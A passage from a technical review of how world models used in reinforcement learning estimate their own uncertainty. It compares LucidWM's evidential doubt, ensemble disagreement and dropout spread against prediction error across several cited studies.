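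- without any transitions, the doubt is 1;
- with transitions, the doubt is at least *K* times the smallest target probability, and unless the target is uniform, the excess over that value shrinks in proportion to β/*N*.

In the earlier example, where the three classes had six, two and zero outcomes, β = 0.1 gives a doubt of about 0.24, close to the 0.20 from the count. Wen and colleagues conclude that the penalty never leaves the model more confident than the count would.

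The proof treats each combination of state and action separately and keeps its target fixed. In a real network, all combinations share the same weights, and the targets change as the model learns. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the shared weights and argue that they let the penalty lower the evidence wherever no transition supports it. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The proof also applies the penalty to combinations that the agent has never tried, whereas training can apply it only to recorded ones, so the network's uncertainty about an untried kick depends on how it generalizes.

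The proof also applies the penalty once per combination, as Bayes' rule does with a prior. But the training loss, as Wen and colleagues write it, contains the penalty at each transition. If so, the number of visits, *N*, cancels, as it did for Shen and colleagues. If the outcome is certain and the fit has a weight of 1, minimizing the loss gives evidence of roughly *N*/β when the penalty applies once and roughly 1/β when it applies at every transition, where β is the penalty's weight. For the weights Wen and colleagues tried, between 0.0003 and 0.01, 1/β is between 100 and about 3,300, regardless of the number of visits.

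The comparison with the count also depends on the target. In the example, the target gives the class that never occurred a probability of 0.067, the prior's share after eight visits, so the number of visits is already in the target before the network learns anything. In LucidWM, the target combines the network's own prediction with the next image, and no count is added. Doubt can still fall during training as the targets get sharper, but that would measure how well the model recognizes its latent states, not how often it has visited them.

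### Testing the reply with a random outcome

Even if every assumption holds, the learned doubt approaches *K* times the smallest target probability as *N* grows, and this value is generally not 0. Wen and colleagues mention that the doubt exceeds the count by more when every class has occurred, but they do not work out the limit. The figures below are inferred from their theorem, not results they report.

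In this example, a jump has two outcomes, landing and falling, and the target is the prediction from a table of counts with *W* = 2. If we ignore LucidWM's minimum of 0.01, the table gives the lowest doubt that Proposition 4 allows.

| | 10 visits | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | Unlimited visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count formula, whatever the outcomes | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Learned doubt, always lands | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
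| Learned doubt, lands 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Learned doubt, lands 70% of the time | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Learned doubt, lands 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learned doubt matches the count only if the outcome is always the same. For the 70/30 jump, a doubt of 0.6 corresponds to 1.33 units of evidence, all of it for landing. After a million jumps, 300,000 of which ended in falls, the network would still output zero evidence for falling. Its correct prediction of a 30 per cent chance of falling would come entirely from the prior.

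The bottom row is for the fair coin. By this theorem, the learned doubt about it is still 1 after ten thousand tosses, the same as for an untossed coin.

A single surprise can also raise the learned doubt sharply. After eight visits, six ending in one class, two in another and none in the third, the learned doubt can be as low as 0.20. If the ninth visit ends in the third class, the learned doubt is at least 0.45, while the count formula gives 0.18.

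LucidWM's latent variables have 16 or 32 classes, which makes the problem smaller in many cases. Suppose a jump leads to one of two classes out of 32, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and never to the other 30 classes. The smallest target probability then approaches 0, and so does the lowest possible doubt, although the jump is as random as before. If all 32 classes occur and the rarest has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible doubt is 0.032. If all are equally likely, it is 1. This minimum depends only on the rarest class, so it is not a reliable measure of randomness either.

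### Is the learned doubt epistemic?

The 0.6 that remains for the 70/30 jump comes from chance. It is not epistemic, because the network has already learned the odds and more jumps would not lower the doubt. On this reading of Proposition 4, the learned doubt mixes epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty from chance. It is purely epistemic only in special cases, such as when at least one class never occurs and the target contains a correct count.

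A second difficulty is that, at the minimum, the doubt is exactly *K* times the smallest predicted probability (2 × 0.3 for the 70/30 jump). Wherever training has reached this minimum, the doubt therefore adds no information to the prediction. It can add information only where the network is away from the minimum, above all for combinations that it has not trained on. That may be enough to detect unfamiliar situations, but the theorem does not cover how a shared network behaves there, so only experiments can show whether it is.

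How much it matters that the doubt mixes chance with inexperience depends on what the doubt is used for. Prediction error includes error due to chance, so doubt that stays high for a random jump could rank errors better than a pure count. Too much doubt may also be better than too little for an agent that needs to avoid unreliable predictions. The mixture is harmful for exploration because high doubt would draw the agent back to the fair coin, just as high entropy would.

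## Do doubt and error fall together as a world model trains?

The theory doesn't determine how doubt behaves in a trained network, so Wen and colleagues measured it during a single training run of LucidWM on the cheetah task, the one in which the model predicted the same 24 steps at six checkpoints. They measured error by comparing predicted and real images pixel by pixel, and calculated doubt from the transition network's evidence alone.

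| Measure | 48,000 steps | 180,000 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt, one step ahead | 0.194 | 0.093 | 2.1 times lower |
| Doubt, average over 24 steps | 0.181 | 0.096 | 1.9 times lower |
| Pixel error, one step ahead (first checkpoint = 1) | 1 | 0.04 | 24.6 times lower |
| Pixel error, average over 24 steps (first checkpoint = 1) | 1 | 0.26 | 3.9 times lower |
| Predictive entropy, average over 24 steps | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.3 times higher |

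The doubt fell at every checkpoint, both one step ahead and on average, while the entropy rose.

Doubt and error both fell, but error fell faster. If we scale the doubt to equal the error at the first checkpoint, then at the last checkpoint the scaled doubt is about 12 times the error one step ahead and about twice the error for the 24-step average. This mismatch is at least on the cautious side, whereas the straight line fitted to a curve became more overconfident with every observation.

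Converting doubt to error with a power law doesn't help much. The error would have to vary as the doubt to the power of 4.4 for one step ahead, but to the power of 2.1 for the average, so no single power law fits both.

### Latent probabilities and pixels

Wen and colleagues write that this experiment tests whether the model's belief is calibrated. Their formula for the expected squared error, from the table of counts, multiplies a factor that depends only on the prediction by *u*/(*W* + *u*), where *u* is the doubt. With *W* = 2, the second factor falls from 0.088 to 0.044 as the doubt falls from 0.194 to 0.093, so the expected squared error would have halved if the prediction had stayed the same. But the prediction changed, and the rise in entropy suggests that the first factor grew. If it did, the formula implies a fall of less than half.

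The gap between this twofold fall and the 24.6-fold fall in pixel error does not show that the model was badly calibrated, because the two errors are in different units. The formula gives the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the latent classes. Pixel error compares two images, so it also depends on the decoder, the network that turns latent states back into images. The decoder improves with training too. If it produced a blurred cheetah at 48,000 steps and a sharp one at 180,000, the pixel error would fall even if the transition network had not improved.

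The experiment therefore shows that the doubt and the pixel error fell at different rates, but it cannot show whether the doubt was the right size at any checkpoint. A direct test would compare the predicted class probabilities with the classes that the same checkpoint's encoder assigns to the real next images. Singh could check the size of the disagreement in the four-legged robot's model because both the predictions and the recordings consisted of the robot's joint positions and velocities.

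The ranking is also hard to judge from this run, because doubt and error both trended downward over the six checkpoints. Comparing prediction depths is more informative, and there doubt tracked error poorly. Between the first and last checkpoints, the ratio of average error over 24 steps to one-step error grew more than sixfold, because training improved the first step far more than the later ones. The same ratio for doubt rose only from 0.93 to 1.03, although doubt was highest at step 24 among the steps shown.

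### More data or more training?

At 180,000 simulator steps, the agent had 3.75 times as much experience as at 48,000, but the network had also gone through many more weight updates. Either could have lowered the model's uncertainty.

If we treat the average doubt as a single value, 0.194 corresponds to about 8 units of evidence and 0.093 to about 20, so the evidence grew by a factor of 2.3. In a table of counts, 3.75 times as many visits would have lowered the doubt from 0.194 to 0.06. We can't conclude much from the slower fall because we don't know how many of the new steps resembled the chosen stretch.

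As with the evidential networks that Jürgens and colleagues tested, an uncertainty estimate can fall just because training continues. Each of the five predictors in Singh's robot model also outputs a standard deviation of its own, which the designers took as a measure of randomness in the environment. The released code trains it with the squared error of a sample drawn from the predicted bell curve. On average, that loss is

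(predicted mean − real outcome)² + σ²

which is lowest when the standard deviation *σ* is 0, however noisy the outcomes are. In 75 training runs, Singh found that the upper and lower limits on *σ* kept shrinking, at about the normal speed at which the training algorithm changes any weight. On artificial data whose true noise varied 25-fold, *σ* ended up 22 times too small and did not follow the noise. A plot of this *σ* against training time would look like a model growing more certain as it learns.

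Another example comes from Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*. They expected a world model's epistemic uncertainty to fall as the model became more accurate, and built a training method on that expectation. They worked with the same type of four-legged robot and used the disagreement among five predictors:

1. Train the model for 60 iterations, and record how much the predictors disagree two steps ahead at the end of this period. This gives a threshold of 0.0808.
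2. From then on, stop each training rollout when the disagreement reaches the threshold, but never before the fourth step.
3. As the disagreement falls, let the rollouts grow towards a maximum of 32 steps.

They report that the disagreement fell and the rollouts grew longer, but they give no figures for the fall. The dataset stayed the same throughout, at about six million recorded transitions, so the disagreement fell without any new experience. A model can learn more from data it already has, and its uncertainty should then fall, but this result doesn't show how uncertainty responds to more data.

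The method saved computation, needing 72 per cent fewer rollout steps to match the accuracy of training with 32-step rollouts throughout. This does not show that the disagreement tracked the error, because the model was just as accurate when Zymla and colleagues replayed the same schedule of rollout lengths without consulting the uncertainty. They also say that the threshold is a practical stopping rule, with no guarantee about how often errors exceed it.

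How far the uncertainty fell depended on how they measured it. They also tried the spread of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units and which Kendall and Gal used. With 10 or 40 per cent of the units switched off, the spread never fell far enough below its early level for the rollouts to grow beyond the minimum of four steps. It fell far enough only with 80 per cent switched off.

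To isolate the effect of data, researchers can train separate networks on datasets of different sizes, as Kendall and Gal did in 2017. Their distance-estimating network's epistemic variance fell faster than its error with more data. They also trained networks to label objects in street scenes, using a quarter, half and all of the training images, and measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

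| Share of training data | Overlap | Epistemic variance (thousandths) | Aleatoric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 57.2% | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half | 62.9% | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All | 67.5% | 1.36 | 0.111 |

With four times the data, the shortfall from perfect overlap and the epistemic variance fell at nearly the same rate, by factors of 1.3 and 1.4. The aleatoric entropy had no clear trend. When Kendall and Gal removed the most uncertain pixels, accuracy on the remaining ones was higher. The results were similar whether they modelled only epistemic or only aleatoric uncertainty, so a good ranking is not evidence of which kind of uncertainty produced it.

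Studies of evidential networks, the family to which LucidWM belongs, have had mixed results on whether uncertainty falls with more data. The evidential classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested kept an almost constant epistemic uncertainty. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compared methods for yes-or-no classification, average uncertainty on test data rose for evidential deep learning but fell or stayed level for every other method. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tested MoDEX, a newer related method, on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set fell. We therefore can't infer whether LucidWM's uncertainty would fall with more data just from the fact that it is evidential.

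A levelling-off in uncertainty is not necessarily a fault either. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a study of wind-power forecasts, found that epistemic uncertainty fell more slowly once the model had learned the main patterns. The slowdown began at about 30 per cent of the data for an ensemble of networks and about 50 per cent for a method that learns a distribution over each weight.

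The same experimental design would answer this question for LucidWM. Researchers could train one model on 48,000 recorded steps and another on 180,000, with the same number of weight updates, and compare their uncertainty on episodes that neither had trained on.

### Ranking steps at the same depth

The one-step doubt hardly grew along the cheetah's rollout, but a rollout that has gone wrong once usually stays wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore combine the doubts of all the steps so far into a quantity they call trust. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the doubts at successive imagined steps, each averaged over the parts of the latent state, then

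trust after *n* steps = (1 − u₁)/0.99 × (1 − u₂)/0.99 × … × (1 − uₙ)/0.99

Dividing by 0.99 makes a step's factor exactly 1 when its doubt is at the minimum of 0.01, so trust never rises along a rollout.

In an example from Wen and colleagues, an eight-step rollout has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 everywhere else. Trust is 1 for the first two steps, drops to 0.61 at the third and 0.37 at the fourth, and stays at 0.37 until the end. The one-step doubt returns to 0.01 at the fifth step, even though every prediction from then on builds on two poorly supported ones. Wen and colleagues also considered passing the doubt from each imagined state to the next with a standard rule for combining uncertain beliefs. On a trained cheetah model, that rule gave the same doubt at the fifteenth step as at the first.

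Because trust is multiplied across steps, small differences in doubt change it a lot. If every step had the first checkpoint's average doubt of 0.181, trust after 15 steps would be 0.06. With the last checkpoint's average of 0.096, it would be 0.26.

To test whether low trust identifies bad predictions, Wen and colleagues started from 480 real states in each training run and imagined 15 steps from each. They then dropped the 20% of imagined steps with the lowest trust and measured how far the average error of the rest fell. When they pooled all depths on three tasks, dropping the deepest steps worked as well as using trust or entropy. This is the depth artefact again, since trust is defined so that it shrinks along a rollout.

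They therefore repeated the test separately at each depth, where counting steps cannot help. The results below are averages over ten runs on four tasks: the cheetah, a walker, a finger that spins an object, and a pole balanced on a cart.

| How the steps were ranked | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Trust over the whole rollout | 11.0% |
| Trust over two steps | 9.3% |
| Doubt of one step | 6.8% |
| Doubt of the model's updated state estimate | 4.2% |
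| Predictive entropy | 3.6% |
| Depth alone | 0.0% |

This is better evidence than the six checkpoints, because neither depth nor a shared trend over training can produce it. Trust reduced the error in all ten runs. At a depth of one step, trust and doubt rank the predictions identically, so trust's advantage must come entirely from deeper steps, where it reflects what happened earlier in the rollout.

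An improvement of 11 per cent is modest. A perfect ranking would give a 30 per cent improvement if the errors at each depth were distributed like the absolute values of a bell curve. The real errors may be more or less uneven than that, so the comparison is rough, but trust clearly fails to flag many of the worst predictions.

The test also can't show why some steps had low trust. A galloping cheetah may be harder to predict than a standing one, however much experience the model has of both. The ranking could be the same whether doubt tracked experience, the difficulty of the movement, or the randomness of the outcome.

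The cause is easier to see in one rollout from Crafter, a game in which an agent explores a randomly generated landscape. Wen and colleagues replayed a sequence of actions that had led the real agent past lava, but no lava appeared in the imagined version. After six steps, trust had fallen to 0.16, compared with a median of 0.42 for thirty rollouts that started in calm scenes.

### Does doubt rise outside the model's experience?

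If uncertainty measures a lack of experience, it should also rise when the model is given something new. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, hypothesize that world models make errors mainly where their training data are sparse. If so, an uncertainty estimate that rises where data are sparse should also predict error well. To investigate, they built a 427-hour dataset from 210 tasks, with working simulators.

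The maze with the sealed door tests the first half of this reasoning. These are the scores for each of the four world models that Wen and colleagues added their method to, where 0.5 is again chance.

| World model | Doubt | Same formula without their training | Entropy | One-step pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
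| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Doubt had the highest score on every model. It outscored the second column, which applies the doubt formula to the unmodified world models, so the evidence penalty and the other changes to training appear to matter. This is a fairly weak test, though, because an ordinary model's raw outputs can all shift by the same amount without changing its predictions, so their total has no fixed meaning.

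The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that doubt predicts error. On three of the four models, the one-step pixel error was lower for the new room in 84 to 90 per cent of the comparisons between a new view and a familiar one. Wen and colleagues explain that the new room has familiar walls, which produce sharp predictions. The doubt correctly identified the room as new, but it would have ranked these pixel errors the wrong way round. The errors come from the unmodified models, so LucidWM's own might differ, and a model can draw a wall accurately while being wrong about the layout behind it. Even so, unfamiliarity is clearly not the same as error, and an estimate can detect unfamiliarity well but rank errors poorly.

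The scores in this test also use the doubt after the model has received the image of the new room, so they show that doubt can be used to detect a changed environment, not that it would have signaled the change in advance. Detection was stable over training, with doubt scoring above chance at all 38 checkpoints of one maze model, from 0.1 to 3.8 million frames. On 25 of 29 walks into the room, doubt also rose above an alarm level based on familiar views, while the same formula applied to the unmodified model never did.

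A second test uses imagined futures and needs no new images. Wen and colleagues started rollouts from real states and replaced the agent's actions with random ones. They divided the average doubt under random actions by the average under the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means no response. For the cheetah, the ratio was 2.3 to 4.3 for doubt and 1.0 to 2.2 for entropy, depending on the world model. Across all the tasks with published ratios, the ratio for doubt ranged from 1.15 to 5.62 and was the highest in every comparison, though some margins were tiny. For R2-Dreamer in Crafter, the ratio was 1.15 for doubt and 1.14 for a method that samples the network's weights.

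Ratios of this kind are a poor way to compare different measures, because they depend on where each scale starts. A rise in doubt from 0.02 to 0.05 would give a ratio of 2.5, while a rise in entropy from 1.00 to 1.10 would give only 1.1, even if every random rollout had higher entropy than every real one. The score used in the maze would avoid this problem because it depends only on order. The ratios also don't measure prediction error, because they compare two sets of imagined futures with each other and not with the simulator.

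A more detailed version with the walker did measure how far the imagined states drifted from the model's experience. Over 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each, they ended up about twice as far from familiar states as any familiar state was from its own neighbours. Within ten steps, the median doubt was higher than on 95 per cent of familiar states, and by the end nine in ten rollouts were above that level. The unmodified model's imagined states drifted equally far, but doubt calculated for it with the same formula did not respond to the drift.

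The doubt also rose before each of twenty consecutive falls of the cheetah, typically four steps ahead, while the entropy of the same predictions never reached its own alarm level. To judge how useful that warning is, we would also need to know how often it occurs when no fall follows.

Wen and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves, including the seventeen competing measures (eleven in each of the two main tests). In the test with random actions, they gave the competing measures the same latent information as their own method, which makes that comparison fairer. But they also chose the tasks, settings and scores. Nobody outside the group seems to have published a replication or criticism of LucidWM.

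## Does disagreement between models shrink for the right reason?

An ensemble uses the disagreement between its predictors as its uncertainty estimate, so it needs no separate output for evidence. This disagreement should shrink because the agent has gathered more experience. But it can also shrink because the predictors make the same mistake, share most of their parts, or are larger networks than before, and the amount of disagreement doesn't indicate the cause.

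### How data bring predictors together

Predictors that start from different random weights end up somewhat different after training. Designers often add variety by training each one on its own bootstrap sample, *N* transitions drawn at random with replacement from the *N* recorded ones. Each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the recorded transitions and repeats some of the others. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses both sources of variety for an ensemble of seven world models.

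A simple predictor shows why this works. Suppose the length of a leap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and each predictor stores the average of its own bootstrap sample. After *N* leaps, these averages have a standard deviation of about 10/√*N* centimetres, which is 2 after 25 leaps and 0.5 after 400. That is also the typical distance between the average of the recorded leaps and the true average, so the disagreement has the right size and falls at the right rate.

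Disagreement also leaves out the 10 centimetres due to chance, because all the predictors settle on the same average. So an agent that explores wherever disagreement is high will eventually stop tossing the fair coin.

Something similar happens in a neural network, although it doesn't store a separate average for each situation. Where the cheetah has practised a movement many times, training makes all the predictors fit the same outcomes, so their predictions are close together. For a kick it has never tried, there are no outcomes to fit, so the predictions depend on each predictor's starting weights and training samples and are usually farther apart.

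Researchers compute the spread in different ways. The robot model that Singh tested uses the standard deviation of the five predicted averages, computed separately for each of the 45 numbers that describe the robot. Berger and colleagues use a divergence, so two bell curves with the same centre but different widths also count as disagreeing.

In *WIMLE*, each world model takes random numbers as an extra input, so it can predict different outcomes for the same action. The uncertainty is the standard deviation over all the outcomes from all the models, so it includes random variation within each model as well as disagreement between models. For example, suppose one model predicts 9 and 11 and another predicts 13 and 15. The total variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the difference between the models' averages and 1 from the variation within each model.

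### Agreement without more data

Disagreement does not reflect an error that all the predictors share. Suppose every predictor of the cheetah's torso position is off by the same 3 centimetres after a footfall, because none of them can represent the impact. Limited data gives each predictor an individual error of about 4 centimetres as well. The average of five predictors then has a typical error of √(9 + 16/5), or 3.5 centimetres. With sixteen times as much data, the individual errors shrink to 1 centimetre. Disagreement falls by a factor of four, but the typical error only falls to 3.0 centimetres.

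This is the same problem as fitting a straight line to a curve, but with an ensemble instead of a posterior. Singh cites a 2020 paper by Abbas and colleagues that separated random noise, uncertainty about a model's parameters, and the inadequacy of the model itself. An ensemble's spread can at most measure the uncertainty about parameters.

Making the networks larger can also reduce their disagreement. In theory, a larger network should be more uncertain, because more settings of its weights fit the same data. Less data should also mean more uncertainty. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reports the opposite in experiments with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data. Fellaji and Pennerath consider this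 a serious problem for applications such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, which rely on high epistemic uncertainty where the model lacks experience.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers a possible explanation for the effect of size. It starts with an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. Suppose the predictions of single networks trained on the same data differ by about 4 centimetres, and the true value is as far from their average as a typical prediction is. If each member averages 16 such networks, the members' predictions differ by only 4/√16, or 1 centimetre, but the true value is no closer to their average.

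| Five members, each made of | Disagreement (cm) | Typical error of the average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 4 | 4.4 |
| 16 networks | 1 | 4.0 |

Averaging removed most of the disagreement but very little of the error. Both rows use the same data, so the truth is equally uncertain in both.

The paper proves that uncertainty collapses in this way for ensembles of ensembles. Its hypothesis is that a large network can behave like an ensemble of smaller ones, so its output is already an average. Experiments with wider networks showed a similar collapse. The paper also describes a way to extract these smaller networks from a large one, which recovered some of the lost epistemic uncertainty. This supports the hypothesis, because there would be nothing to recover if the large network had simply learned more from the data.

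Checkpoints from one training run are all the same size, so this effect cannot explain a fall in disagreement from one checkpoint to the next. It could explain a fall from one generation of a world model to the next. If a designer doubled the width of the networks and also collected more data, the change in disagreement would not show how much the new data had contributed.

Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions under dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and dropout switches it off half of the time, which makes the prediction 0. If the observed values average 10, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts 10 whenever the weight is on. The sampled predictions are then 0 or 10 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 5, however many observations the model has trained on.

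Larger networks can behave better than this. In Kendall and Gal's distance-estimating network, the dropout variance fell by a factor of 2.8 with four times the data. But the spread depends heavily on the share of units the designer switches off. Zymla and colleagues tried three settings, and the rollouts grew under only one of them.

### Five predictors with most of their weights in common

The predictors in an ensemble are often far from independent. In the four-legged robot's model, one recurrent network summarises the recent history, and five small networks, or heads, each make a prediction from that summary. Each predictor shares 89 per cent of its weights with the other four. If the summary leaves out something important, all five heads lack it.

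Singh compared the disagreement with the error of the average prediction at six depths, using 20 trajectories from the published dataset. One imagined step lasts 0.02 seconds, and each row covers all steps up to its depth. The last column is for the standard deviation that each predictor also outputs for its own prediction.

| Depth | Error ÷ disagreement (calibrated: 0.80) | Errors within one standard deviation (calibrated: 68%) | Error ÷ each predictor's own stated deviation |
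|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 1,827 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 3,034 |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 4,525 |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 11,683 |
| 128 | 34.2 | 4.4% | 14,934 |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 20,669 |

The disagreement is already far too small at the first step, before errors have had time to accumulate. A check that Singh had specified in advance found the shortfall spread fairly evenly across the 45 numbers, rather than limited to a few joints or sensors.

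The deviations that the predictors output can't be used to measure their error, because the training loss rewards a deviation of zero. The method discards these deviations before they reach the agent, so disagreement between the predictors is the only uncertainty estimate that affects what the robot learns.

To find out how much the shared weights matter, Singh trained five complete models separately and compared them with five-headed models of the same type. Singh trained both kinds for 2,500 iterations on the same eight episodes and tested them on two others.

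| Depth | Error ÷ disagreement, shared | Error ÷ disagreement, separate | Coverage, shared | Coverage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 36% | 50% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 8% | 15% |
| 368 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 6% | 15% |

At a depth of one step, the separate models disagreed 1.56 times as much as the heads, but their average prediction was no more accurate. Since both were trained on the same episodes, experience cannot explain the difference in disagreement. At a hundred steps, the ratio of error to disagreement halved. Most of that improvement came from greater disagreement, and the rest from smaller errors.

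The test episodes contain only four independent trajectories, but Singh repeated the comparison, holding out each of the ten episodes once. The ratio improved by a factor of 1.8 over the resulting 20 trajectories. The separate models also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total and were trained on the data in different orders, so the shared weights may not explain the whole difference. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the gain was again 1.8, but that comparison was too small to confirm the gain.

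Training history also matters. The published checkpoint has the same five-headed design as Singh's own models, but at a hundred steps on the same four trajectories, its ratio was 25.7, compared with 10.5 for Singh's. Nobody has recorded which episodes the published checkpoint trained on, so it is unclear whether more data, more training or some other setting made it more overconfident.

### Averaging the predictions at every step

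The published code also prevents disagreement from building up over a rollout. After each imagined step, it averages the five heads' predictions and starts all five heads from that average in the next step. The disagreement at step 100 therefore measures only how much the heads differ in predicting that one step. On four trajectories, the disagreement grew by a factor of 1.6 between the first step and step 368, while the error grew by a factor of 13.

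Singh instead let each predictor continue from its own predictions. Two predictors whose predictions of where a foot lands differ slightly can then predict quite different strides. At a hundred steps, this raised the published model's coverage from 4.6 to 33 per cent without retraining. With five separately trained models, coverage reached 60 per cent on the four held-out trajectories, not far below the target of 68. An ensemble of three separate models reached 48 per cent on the larger set of 20 trajectories.

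Much of the overconfidence at depth therefore came from how the designers built and ran the ensemble, not from a general limit on what disagreement can measure. Some overconfidence remained even with separate models and separate rollouts, as we would expect if the predictors also share mistakes.

Singh also tested a correction that multiplies the disagreement by a different factor at each depth. When the factors were fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the share of errors within one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the target at all six depths. But at a hundred steps, only 84 per cent of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95 per cent, because very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. On episodes outside a model's training data, the correction succeeded in only 72 of 180 tests.

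### Did disagreement rank the errors no better than chance?

Singh calculated the correlation between disagreement and error separately for each of the 45 numbers in the robot's state. At a depth of one step, with 20 trajectories, the correlation was positive for 44 of the 45, and the average was 0.66. An early version of the analysis used only four trajectories and found a positive correlation for 23, about as many as expected by chance. Disagreement seemed unable to rank the errors in that version because the sample was so small, and a correlation calculated from four points can easily have the wrong sign.

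Counting positive correlations can also exaggerate the link between disagreement and error. At 128 steps, all 45 correlations were positive. But when Singh paired each trajectory's disagreement with a different trajectory's errors, about 42 of the 45 were still positive on average, because both quantities grow with depth in every rollout. At one step, where depth cannot contribute, the same mismatched pairing gave only about 15. The 44 positive correlations at one step are therefore stronger evidence than the 45 at 128 steps. Neither count remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so Singh treats them only as a check on the direction of the relationship.

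The better evidence comes from combining all 45 numbers into one error and one disagreement. Over whole trajectories, the linear correlation between the two was 0.61. It fell to 0.42 after Singh removed the effects of depth and of differences in difficulty between rollouts. Disagreement is thus better at identifying which rollouts are going wrong than when they go wrong.

A designer could also use the size of the change that the model predicts at each step, which the model already produces. Over 70 stretches of a hundred steps, disagreement correlated with the error at 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the size of the predicted change. Over whole trajectories the correlations were closer, at 0.61 and 0.47, and the difference was too uncertain to tell which signal was better.

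Singh didn't train an agent inside the model, so these results don't show what the undersized disagreement would cost.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

The robot's model predicts physical quantities such as joint angles, whereas Berger and colleagues tested disagreement in models that learn from camera images and predict in a latent state, as PlaNet and Dreamer do. They used four simulated tasks (the cheetah, a walker, a one-legged hopper, and a pole on a cart), with five training runs of a million steps on each. They tested two versions of the latent state, one with continuous values and one with 32 variables of 32 classes each.

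To compare familiar and unfamiliar situations, they did the following in each run:

1. Collect rollouts from 1,000 random starting states.
2. Select the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar, and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar.
3. From each of these, imagine ten rollouts of 50 steps, letting the trained agent choose its actions from the imagined states.
4. Run the same actions in the simulator and compare the body positions. An additional network, trained with the world model, converts the latent states into physical ones.

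In rollouts from familiar states, the error grew while the disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but soon dropped to the same level, although the error kept growing. The error from unfamiliar states fell when the model received a new image at each step, so those starting states were not simply impossible to predict.

Berger and colleagues explain this with what they call an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the model's predictions drift. Suppose the cheetah is on its back. Most of the training data show it running, so the transition network predicts a state slightly closer to running at each step. After several steps, the imagined cheetah is galloping while the simulated one is still on its back. All five predictors have trained on plenty of galloping, so their predictions agree.

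The invented numbers below show how this separates disagreement from error. A value of 0 means the cheetah is galloping steadily, and 10 means it is lying on its back. The real cheetah stays at 10, but the model predicts that the value halves at every step. The disagreement about each step is a tenth of the value at the start of that step.

| Step | Imagined value | Real value | Error | Disagreement |
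|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.13 |

The disagreement is a reasonable measure of how well the training data support the next step from the imagined state, but it doesn't measure how far that state is from the real one. Because of this distinction, Wen and colleagues multiply the uncertainties from each step into a measure of trust that cannot rise again during a rollout.

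Adding up the disagreement would work in this example, because the total is always a fifth of the error. It would help less in the rollouts that started from familiar states, where the disagreement was low and steady, so its total would roughly track the number of steps. Separate rollouts for each predictor, which helped with the four-legged robot, might not help either if all the predictors drift towards the same gallop. Berger and colleagues suspect that a better uncertainty measure alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent model has to change.

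### How strong is the evidence for an attractor?

Averaged over 500 rollouts for each type of start, the gap between disagreement and error grew in both versions of the latent state. Part of the drop in disagreement was inevitable because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for having the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This selection effect does not explain why the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the network that converts latent states into body positions has limited accuracy, so some of the measured error may come from that network.

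The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Berger and colleagues took the best training run for each task, reduced its latent states to two dimensions, and drew arrows showing the average direction of movement. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of arrows. They did the same for an ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar simulated cheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with growing error and high disagreement. They describe these plots as observations, not definitive findings, and leave a formal description of the attractor to future work. The two models differ in more than their inputs, so the comparison doesn't prove that latent states are the cause.

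In Wen and colleagues' test with the walker, random actions led to imagined states far from the model's experience, which suggests that the agent's actions affect the drift back to familiar states. Berger and colleagues let a trained agent respond to the imagined states, and such an agent steers towards movements it has practised. They also used rollouts with a fixed list of actions to produce unfamiliar states, because those actions gradually stop fitting the imagined situation. The drift may therefore depend on the combination of the model and the agent, but this is only a possible explanation because the two groups used different models and measures.

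A rollout can also lose information without drifting towards a particular behaviour. If the latent state loses an obstacle's position, as in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical example, all the predictors could agree that the path is clear.

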